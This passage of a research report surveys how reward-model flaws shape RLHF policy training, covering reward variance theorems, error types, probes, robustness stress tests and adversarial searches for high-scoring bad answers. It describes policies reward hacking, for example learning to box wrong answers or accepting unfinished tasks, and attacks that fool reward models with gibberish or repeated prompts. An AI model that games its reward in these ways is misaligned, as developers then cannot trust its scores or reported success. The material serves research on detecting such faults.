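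Shared ancestry is the least understood of these factors. In *RewardBench 2*, the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 but gave three of the weakest PPO results, and trying a second KL penalty setting didn't close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu were trained from the same base model, so a fairly small difference in later training was enough to produce this result. The researchers also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, but they didn't show that this causes the failures. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, shared ancestry didn't determine the outcome. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B gave no improvement to a policy from the same family, while InternLM2-7B, from a different family, came third. *RewardBench 2* advises developers who use PPO to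 apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

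## Which errors in a reward model matter to the policy that learns from it?

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart two scores are and how often the policy would write either answer. The size of the gap doesn't matter for best-of-n, which returns the top candidate whether it wins by 5 points or by 0.005. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly is therefore the best possible one for best-of-n, as Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Policy-gradient training changes probabilities in proportion to the gaps and learns only from answers the policy writes, so even a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can be a poor choice for it.

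### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the *reward variance*, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's answers to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

It equals half the average squared gap between two answers drawn from the policy, so it depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Suppose a policy has three possible outputs for a prompt, and two reward models score them:

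| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Awful | one in a billion | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one puts the awful output above the poor one. But the accurate model makes its only large distinction on an output that the policy almost never writes, so its reward variance is just 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for the inaccurate model. If the policy learned to give the good output every time, its average score would rise by only 0.005 under the accurate model and by 0.5 under the inaccurate one. The objective is almost flat under the accurate model, so a policy-gradient algorithm would take 100 times as long to make the same progress. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, even the best policy under the accurate model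 gives the good output only 52% of the time.

Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example. But using one factor for all prompts can't help if a reward model bunches its scores on some prompts and spreads them on others. In real training, the algorithm also estimates the direction of improvement from a few sampled answers. When the variance is low, this estimate can be mostly noise, and rescaling amplifies the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

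### What the theorems say

Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the policy's average true reward on some prompt has risen by γ. Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{start}}}[\hat r(x,y)]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. C depends on γ, the KL weight, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's parameters affect its outputs. A variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. The proof shows that the slope of the objective starts out small and can't steepen quickly. For a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each output, the minimum time grows in proportion to 1/√Var. This matches the hundredfold slowdown in the example.

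Two more theorems concern tabular policies. For any starting policy and any chosen length of time, some reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly yet takes longer than that to raise the true reward by γ. Another reward model achieves the same increase much faster while ranking at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs. With 1,000 outputs, that is at most 0.2%. This model gives the top score to y⁺, an output whose true reward beats the starting average by more than γ, and gives all other outputs low scores in the wrong order. The time it needs is of order 1/π_start(y⁺), where π_start(y⁺) is the starting policy's probability of producing y⁺. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, so accuracy isn't a drawback in itself.

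The remaining theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the starting policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent outputs. One reward model scores A at 1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for B. A policy that often writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the model that rewards A and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B but almost never A, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. This might help explain why some high-scoring reward models in the *RewardBench 2* experiments gave weak PPO results with a policy of different ancestry, but nobody has reported the reward variance in those runs.

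### Six rewards for one small language model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. The reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward. Prompts and answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used 80% of it to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

Five of the reward models differed only in their training pairs. The share of *on-policy* pairs, meaning pairs of answers written by the starting policy, ran from 100% down to zero, and UltraFeedback's own answers made up the rest. A sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the policy's training prompts, which leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged. The researchers then put all the rewards on a common scale:

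| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The rank correlations that Razin and colleagues published fit only one ranking of the reward models by how much they had raised the true reward after the first epoch. The model with 50% on-policy pairs raised it most, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%. The shrunk ArmoRM ranked fifth despite its perfect accuracy. The model trained without any on-policy pairs ranked last, although it was more accurate on UltraFeedback's answers than the four trained with on-policy pairs, and this is the kind of accuracy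 that a fixed benchmark measures.

For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself, which has a lower variance than any of the five. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. High variance therefore helps most in a short run, while ranking errors do more harm as training continues. Policies trained on accurate rewards also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

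This experiment can't fully separate variance from accuracy. The five trained models come in the same order on variance as on accuracy with the policy's own answers, and only the artificially shrunk reward breaks the pattern. The link between variance and true reward was also much weaker when the researchers changed the set-up. The table gives Pearson correlations after one epoch:

| Set-up | Variance and gain in learned reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Variance averaged with accuracy, and gain in true reward |
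|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, with another gold reward model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

With six rewards, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Variance reliably predicts how fast the learned reward will rise, as the theory implies. It predicts the true reward much less well, because a policy can also make rapid progress towards the wrong goal. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward better in all four set-ups, though only weakly in one.

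Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the largest gain in true reward depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy in the main comparison. It produced the largest gains in learned reward, but they did not carry over to the true reward because it was too inaccurate.

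### Five kinds of error

Reward variance is one number for all of a policy's outputs to a prompt, so it can't show which individual scores are doing harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), by an overlapping team, classifies single errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. In the simplest case, each output y has an adjustable number, its *logit*, and raising the logit makes the output more probable. During training the logit changes at the rate

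$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. An output gains from training if it scores above the average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. The classification follows from these two factors:

| Error | Condition | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still low | The score is below the starting policy's average, and the output is not the best one | Benign |
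| Wrong score for a rare output | The starting policy hardly ever writes the output | Benign |
| Low score for a mediocre output | The output is truly better than the starting average and worse than the best output, and more likely than the best output | Can be beneficial: training reaches the best output sooner |
| Top score for a bad output | The bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause overoptimisation |
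| Middling score for a bad output | The score is between the starting average and the best output's score, and the bad output is more likely than the best one | Harmful: training can stall |

A wrong low score is harmless because an output that starts below the average score stays below it, since the average never falls during training. If a chatbot's answers average 0, whether an insult scores −0.5 or −0.9 makes little difference.

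The claim about rare outputs seems to contradict the thousand-output example, in which one wrong score for an output with a probability of 0.1% ruined a fully optimised policy. The guarantee, however, covers only a limited training time T. In the simplest case, where each logit can move independently, a set of misjudged outputs with largest error Δ shifts the policy's probabilities by at most ε up to time T if

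$$\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{misjudged outputs}) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10T}}$$

If the error is 2, the largest possible on the paper's scale from −1 to 1, the outputs must have a starting probability below about one in two million to keep the shift to at most 1% when T is 1. That is only ten steps at the learning rate used in the paper's demonstrations. At twenty steps, the limit drops to about two in a hundred billion. This bound is a worst case, and the shift in real training may be smaller, but a rare error that is harmless in a short run can still decide the outcome if training continues.

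### When a decent answer gets in the way

The beneficial error is the least intuitive of the five. In one demonstration, a policy has five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts by giving the mediocre output half the time and the best output 5% of the time. The researchers trained it once on the true reward and once on an altered reward that scores the mediocre output at −1. The formula above gives the rates at which the logits start to change:

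| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Rate of change | Altered reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the best output becomes less likely at first. The policy gradually comes to give the mediocre output nearly every time, which leaves it little to learn from. Under the altered reward, only the best output scores above average, so its probability rises from the start.

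The policy eventually moves from the mediocre output to the best one, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the bad outputs have almost disappeared and the best output's probability has shrunk to a small number p. The best output scores 0.2 more than the mediocre one, but because the policy rarely produces it, its probability grows at a rate of only about 0.4p². The move therefore takes roughly 2.5/p units of time, which is 250 if p is 1% and 25,000 if p is 0.01%. This time has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily small.

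The theorem compares the time needed to get close to the best possible reward. When the best output starts with probability p₀, that time is at least of order $p_0^{-14/13}$ under the true reward and at most of order $p_0^{-1}$ under the altered one. The difference grows without limit as p₀ shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio increases only tenfold each time the best output becomes ten trillion times rarer. The theorem's conditions are narrow. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The demonstrations start the best output at 5%, 10% or 15%, so they are better evidence that the effect occurs under less extreme conditions. The delay was longest at 5%, and the same pattern appeared when the algorithm learned from sampled outputs.

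Choosing the reward with the higher variance before training would have meant choosing the slower one here. The initial variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the altered one. Under the true reward, the variance collapses only later, as the policy settles on the mediocre output.

The analysis assumes a single prompt and an algorithm that knows the exact direction of improvement and takes extremely small steps. The policy is a *linear softmax*, meaning each output has a fixed list of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The main theorem also assumes that different outputs have unrelated features, so learning about one does not change the logit of another. A neural network usually generalises between similar answers, which can strengthen the effect or reverse it. If the features of the best and the mediocre output are opposed, the delay gets longer and the policy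 may never reach the best output. If they are very similar, penalising the mediocre output also lowers the logit of the best one and can prevent the policy from learning it. For example, penalising a decent proof with one missing step could discourage complete proofs too.

### Should a half-right answer earn half the reward?

The same effect matters when a program computes the reward. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B received prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the model was about equally likely to meet each constraint at the start, both versions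 tended to work.

Partial credit can help. In some runs with unequal constraints, the model quickly learned to meet both under partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward failed when the model almost never met both at the start, because an algorithm can't reinforce a success that it never samples. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* cites other work in which training went better when it started with partial credit and switched to all-or-nothing later.

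### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally bad. *Harm-aware accuracy* excuses some of the errors that the theory classes as benign. For each test item, with a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more rejected answers y⁻, it checks whether

$$\max_{y^-}\hat r(x,y^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\hat r(x,y^+),\; \bar r(x)\big\}$$

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. The reward model passes the item if it ranks the preferred answer first, as in ordinary accuracy, or if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. Suppose that average is 0. A reward model that gives the preferred answer −0.8 and the rejected one −0.3 has misranked the pair but still passes, because training will push the policy away from both. If the rejected answer scored 0.3, the model would fail.

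The measure needs samples from the policy, so the same reward model can have different scores for different policies. It also passes a reward model on every item if the model scores the policy's own answers above everything in the test set, even if the model orders the test answers at random. An error that the measure misses in this way may be serious when the preferred answer is the best available and the policy ought to learn it.

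To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each. They trained each model separately with each of 13 reward models, whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from about 31 to 84. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward, and the researchers averaged three runs for each combination. They compared how well each measure predicted the gain in true reward.

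Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less true reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar with a second dataset, another gold reward model and a GPT model as judge. But the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these results would be convincing alone. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write, as the theory of rare outputs suggests, did not consistently help.

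The accuracy measures were much worse predictors, with negative correlations, when they were computed on RewardBench 2 instead of on the policy's training prompts. The researchers suspect that no measure based on rankings can reliably predict training, because rankings contain too little information about the true reward.

### Why a distance can disagree

STARC and similar distances treat two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that these distances are a poor guide to how fast a policy learns. Dividing all rewards by 100 preserves the order of policies, so the distance is zero, but training with exact gradients takes 100 times as long. In the five-output example, marking down the mediocre output changes the order of policies and speeds up learning, even though the Pearson distance between the true and altered rewards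 is large (about 0.41 if all five outputs count equally).

For a language model that gives one answer and stops, this problem is easy to fix. Normalising the scores removes a common factor, and the baseline in the policy-gradient update removes any constant added to a prompt's scores. In tasks with many steps, normalising doesn't undo the effect of potential shaping on how fast the policy learns.

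A distance can also detect a problem that ranking accuracy does not. Razin and colleagues shrank the ArmoRM reward on half the prompts. The resulting reward has an accuracy of 100%, but its distance from the true reward is above zero, because the prompts no longer share one scale and some policies change rank.

The two approaches give different results because a distance with a regret bound limits the loss from using the learned reward to choose among policies, whatever algorithm produced them, whereas the classification of errors concerns one algorithm, one starting policy and a limited amount of training. The altered reward in the five-output example is useful only if the policy can produce the best output. If another policy never produces it, the altered reward does not teach that policy to favor the mediocre output over the bad ones. A developer who trains once and discards the reward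 may accept this risk, but the reward would be a poor choice to publish for others to use.

### The optimiser and the moving policy

Later work also shows that a reward model's quality depends on the optimiser. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares ways of training a reward model, using a Llama 3.2 policy with 1 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. Three of the reward models, including a standard Bradley–Terry one, performed about equally well under best-of-n. Under PPO, the gold score soon deteriorated with the other two, while the standard one avoided this rapid decline. Testing only with best-of-n would therefore have given no reason to prefer the standard model. The "variance" in the title is a reward model's uncertainty about a single score, not the spread of scores across a policy's answers.

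Similar differences appear in reasoning tasks. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, reward models that score each step of a solution are often better for selecting or searching among candidates than models that score only the whole solution. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where scores for whole solutions can give better policies. Step-by-step scores can lead to severe exploitation of the reward because they are noisier.

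Any measure taken on the starting policy also goes out of date as the policy changes. Average scores rise, rare answers become common, and the reward variance can collapse, as it did in the five-output example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this problem *adaptivity*. Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy take little compute compared with a training run, so a developer could recompute both at several checkpoints. The experiments described here measured them only on the starting policy, and it is unknown whether later measurements would predict the final result better.

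## Can a learned reward be inspected or stress-tested directly?

A learned reward is a function, so a developer can run it on any input and examine how it computes its score. These checks don't require the true reward, and most don't require training a policy. They can reveal particular faults, but a result with no faults is harder to interpret.

### What the score responds to

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an input affect a network's output. One version computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another blurs one patch of the image at a time and measures how the output changes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied both to learned rewards. They argued that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it, because a goal can stay simple even when achieving it requires complicated behavior.

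The researchers fitted their rewards directly to the true reward, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In one small grid world, a goal block sits in one of two corners and the agent earns 1 point for covering it. The correct calculation is to find the goal in the image before the move, then check whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. But the map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

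They tested this guess by altering the scenes. When they deleted the goal, the learned reward was nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the reward was about 0 when the agent had just reached one of the two.

Despite the flaw visible in the map, this reward still trained a good policy, even in a grid with two goals. There it gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. It would fail in a grid with an object that makes all the goals disappear, because the agent would go to that object instead.

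A sensible saliency map does not guarantee that a learned reward will train a good policy. In the Atari game Breakout, the learned reward responded mainly to the ball, as it should. In Seaquest, it responded mainly to the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Yet policies trained on the two rewards did about equally badly, earning 39% of the return from true-reward training in Breakout and 41% in Seaquest. With the score display removed from Seaquest, the learned reward was much noisier, but its policy earned 58% of what true-reward training achieved under the same conditions. A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the learned reward, but not whether they affect it in the right way. Michaud and colleagues warn that these methods could create a false sense of security.

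### High accuracy on the wrong feature

*Causal confusion* occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies what people care about but isn't the reason they care. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward on 52,326 comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward:

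| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward gave a higher return to the bad policy than to the good one, so a failed optimiser can't explain the results.

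In the feeding task, the reward tracked the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two measures agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most training runs. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and keeps falling, so the reward keeps rising. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

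In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The saliency map showed that joint speed slightly increased the learned reward, because of a weak correlation in the training data. This mattered because spinning produces speeds far outside the usual range. For example, if the reward adds 0.1 points per unit of speed, a speed of 2 adds only 0.2 points, but a speed of 50 adds 5 points, which could exceed anything the arm can earn by reaching the target. Tien and colleagues examined their maps after the policies had failed. Someone who saw the same map beforehand could easily have dismissed such a small effect.

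Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. Missing inputs can also make a policy fail. When the learned reward had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. A developer can therefore check, before training anything, whether the reward's inputs include everything the labellers based their judgements on.

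Mistakes in the labels made the policies much worse, but with two kinds of simulated human error, held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. EPIC distance was also misleading when the researchers measured it on the reward's training data, where rewards learned from faulty labels looked closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels. When they measured it on situations that policies reached during their own training, the rewards learned from perfect labels were closer. Inspecting a reward has the same limitation, because the results depend on which inputs someone chooses.

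### Probing internal representations

A typical reward model for text turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its score is a weighted sum of them, r̂ = h · w. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the answer from h while the reward model stays frozen. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark, MRMBench, from six such probes, for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers, which takes little compute because only the classifier is updated.

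The probes give more detail than a single accuracy figure. On the harder version of the benchmark, which has three grades for each property, the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 87.3% for harmlessness but only 51.5% for correctness. No reward model ranked high on all six properties.

Huo and colleagues also trained policies by PPO against ten reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy and the policies' win rates on each property. Ten reward models is a small sample, like the nine in Frick and colleagues' experiment, so these correlations are similarly imprecise. The ten differed only in base model and amount of training data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. More data probably improves both probe accuracy and the policy, so the correlations don't show that probes can be used to choose between reward models trained on equal amounts of data.

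High probe accuracy shows that h contains the information, but the score may not use it. Suppose h consists of two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and w gives all the weight to length. A probe for correctness would be perfectly accurate, although correctness has no effect on the score. Low probe accuracy is more conclusive because the score is itself a weighted sum of h. If no weighted sum of h separates correct answers from incorrect ones, the score can't either.

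### Changes that should make no difference

Stress tests change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the reward model's verdict and check whether the verdict changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to the pairs of answers in RewardBench. Some put ten quotation marks on either side of the text, introduce typing errors or paraphrase both answers. Others rename the variables in a program or add the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program. Ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench all became less accurate under these changes, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

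In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. One change swapped the two formats, which could cut a reward model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%. Part of the original score had therefore come from recognising the format. Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs also lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

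Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. The table compares it with a standard one:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original → changed | Penalised model, original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
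| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drops even for changes unrelated to paraphrasing, though the model lost some accuracy on the original pairs. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the choices of the model trained with the penalty more often, in up to 59% of cases.

Stability alone proves little, since a reward model that gave every answer the same score would be stable. A drop in accuracy isn't always serious either. For example, a drop caused by typos in both answers matters little if the policy rarely makes typos. A preference for boxed answers is more dangerous, because a policy can learn to box its wrong answers.

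Tests for stylistic bias need to separate bias from ordinary errors. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 is an ordinary error, but a judge is biased if it prefers the right answer at first and then switches when the wrong one cites an invented book. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for twelve biases, including length, confident tone, flattery, and cues about gender or race. They add an irrelevant feature to pairs of answers that people have already labelled, and a strong model checks that the better answer is still better. They measure bias only on pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change. They tested 7 reward models that output scores and 11 judges that write out their verdicts, and found substantial biases that varied widely.

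Even for a well-known bias such as length, results depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found hardly any preference for longer answers in their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers padded with filler, and three of five judges clearly preferred them, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12). When the shorter answer was cut off and the longer one was complete, all five judges usually chose the longer one, so simply penalising length would also penalise completeness.

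The direction of the errors also matters. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Two-thirds of their errors were accepting an incomplete task, which was the most common error for every judge. Rejecting a finished task withholds a reward the agent earned, but accepting an unfinished one rewards the agent for stopping early, which a policy can learn to do every time.

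### Searching for bad answers with high scores

All of these tests look for faults that someone has thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to find bad answers that a reward model overrates. Its objective is to maximise

$$\hat r_1(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat r_2(x,y)$$

where r̂₁ is the reward model under attack, r̂₂ is a second reward model and λ is around 10. The answer must also score higher under r̂₁ than the starting policy's average answer to the same prompt. A very low score from the second model serves as a sign that the answer is really bad.

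Researchers attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. With human judges, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. An attack on one model rarely worked on another. Automated judges missed some of these failures. With Llama 405B as the judge, only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model counted as successful.

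Ordinary training would not necessarily find the answers behind this high success rate. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained ordinary policies for three times the optimal length, human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the resulting attacks as successful. Many of those policies' answers were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. To repair the reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of the search's bad answers to the training comparisons, always as the rejected answer, and trained a new one. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Ordinary policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

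The search took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, which is as long as training an ordinary policy takes, so it isn't a faster replacement for retraining. But it looks for failures directly, whereas a retraining test finds them only if the new policy happens to reach them. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that this attacker, using this second reward model, found no failures. The search would miss answers that both reward models overrate.

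### Right for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict, so a developer can check the explanation too. Suppose one answer comforts an upset user and the other lectures them. A reward model that prefers the comforting answer because it has bullet points is still scored as correct, but a policy trained on it may learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

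*R-Align* calls this *spurious correctness*. Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference explanation for each pair, based on the known label or on human reviewers' comments. It then checks whether the reward model's explanation names the decisive reason. The *fidelity score* is the share of pairs for which both the verdict and the reason are right:

$$F = A\,(1-S)$$

where A is ordinary accuracy and S is the share of correct verdicts with a wrong or missing reason. On the dataset HelpSteer3, the reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy, at 74.1% and 74.7%. But S was 40% for the first and 59% for the second, which gives fidelity scores of 44.5% and 30.6%. Policies trained on the two had very different results. The one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its learned reward rose.

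*R-Align* reports that, on HelpSteer3, a reward model's fidelity score has a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality, compared with 0.37 for its accuracy. The paper doesn't state how many reward models these correlations cover, but the number is almost certainly seven. It lists results for six policies, and assuming a seventh for RRM-32B, with an average score of about 54.8, reproduces five of the six correlations reported across three datasets. Without RRM-32B, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the difference comes from that one model. Fidelity correctly ranked it as the worst of the seven and accuracy did not, but the data don't show that fidelity is much better at ranking the other six.

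A further concern is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches. As a reward model, it had the lowest share of spurious verdicts on all three datasets, between 1.6% and 5.6%, probably in part because the reference explanations were its own. Its checks agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 score (which combines missed matches and false ones) of 0.90, but this was measured on only 53 explanations.

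Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoid part of this problem by starting from reasons that people wrote. A language model splits these into separate points, and a second model counts how many of the points appear among the reward model's five main reasons. Each of the five reasons can match only one human point, so a vague remark can't count several times. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the human points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer points. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. The o3 model checked the lengths, while o3-mini praised the better answer for its emojis and its "Under 100 Characters" heading.

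Wang and colleagues found that training a reward model only to give correct verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded matching reasons, this share fell to 0.05%. A policy trained with the second reward model scored 69% on a standard creative writing test, compared with 62% for a policy trained with the first. With only two reward models, this comparison supports training on reasons but can't show how well a score for reasons predicts policy quality.

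A good explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's verdict may have had other causes and the explanation may be a justification written afterward. One could check this by combining the two kinds of test, removing the feature that the explanation names and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### When disagreement is a warning

A wide spread of scores within an ensemble of reward models can indicate that an answer's score is unreliable. But an error that all the models share doesn't add to the spread, and Afrin and Shihab proved that no other analysis of the scores can reveal it. In the grid world with two rooms, the five networks made different errors, so an ensemble helped. In the feeding task, nearly all the data showed the spoon in front of the patient's face, so networks with different seeds would probably all learn the signed distance and give very high scores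 to moving the spoon behind the head.

Disagreement between reward models is also more useful when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models with different seeds, using a gold reward model to measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for ordinary answers from the starting policy, but −0.70 for the answers their search had found. They conclude that a penalty on disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, because it also affects ordinary answers. Flagging only answers with disagreement far above the usual level would avoid this, and they used such a threshold to select the bad answers for retraining.

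Huo and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs only one reward model. For each of the six properties, they clustered the model's internal representations of labelled answers. During policy training, they discarded any answer whose representation was too far from every cluster, because they considered its score less trustworthy. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. This method could detect an unfamiliar answer even if every model in an ensemble overrated it, but not a familiar kind of answer that the labellers themselves had overrated.

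## Does merging or removing the reward stage avoid the problem?

So far, this report has assumed that a developer fits a reward to labels and then trains a policy on that fixed reward. A developer can instead refit the reward while the policy trains, fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, or replace the learned reward with a program that checks answers.

### What fresh labels repair and what they hide

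When the two stages alternate, labellers compare the current policy's outputs, so they mostly judge the outputs it now produces often. In the thousand-output example, the reward model badly overrates one output, which makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's answers. About two of every 1,000 comparisons between pairs of those answers include it. After optimisation with a KL weight of 0.1, the policy gives that output about 60% of the time, and about 480 of the next 1,000 comparisons pair it with a better one. The reward model refitted after these comparisons is very unlikely to keep the error.

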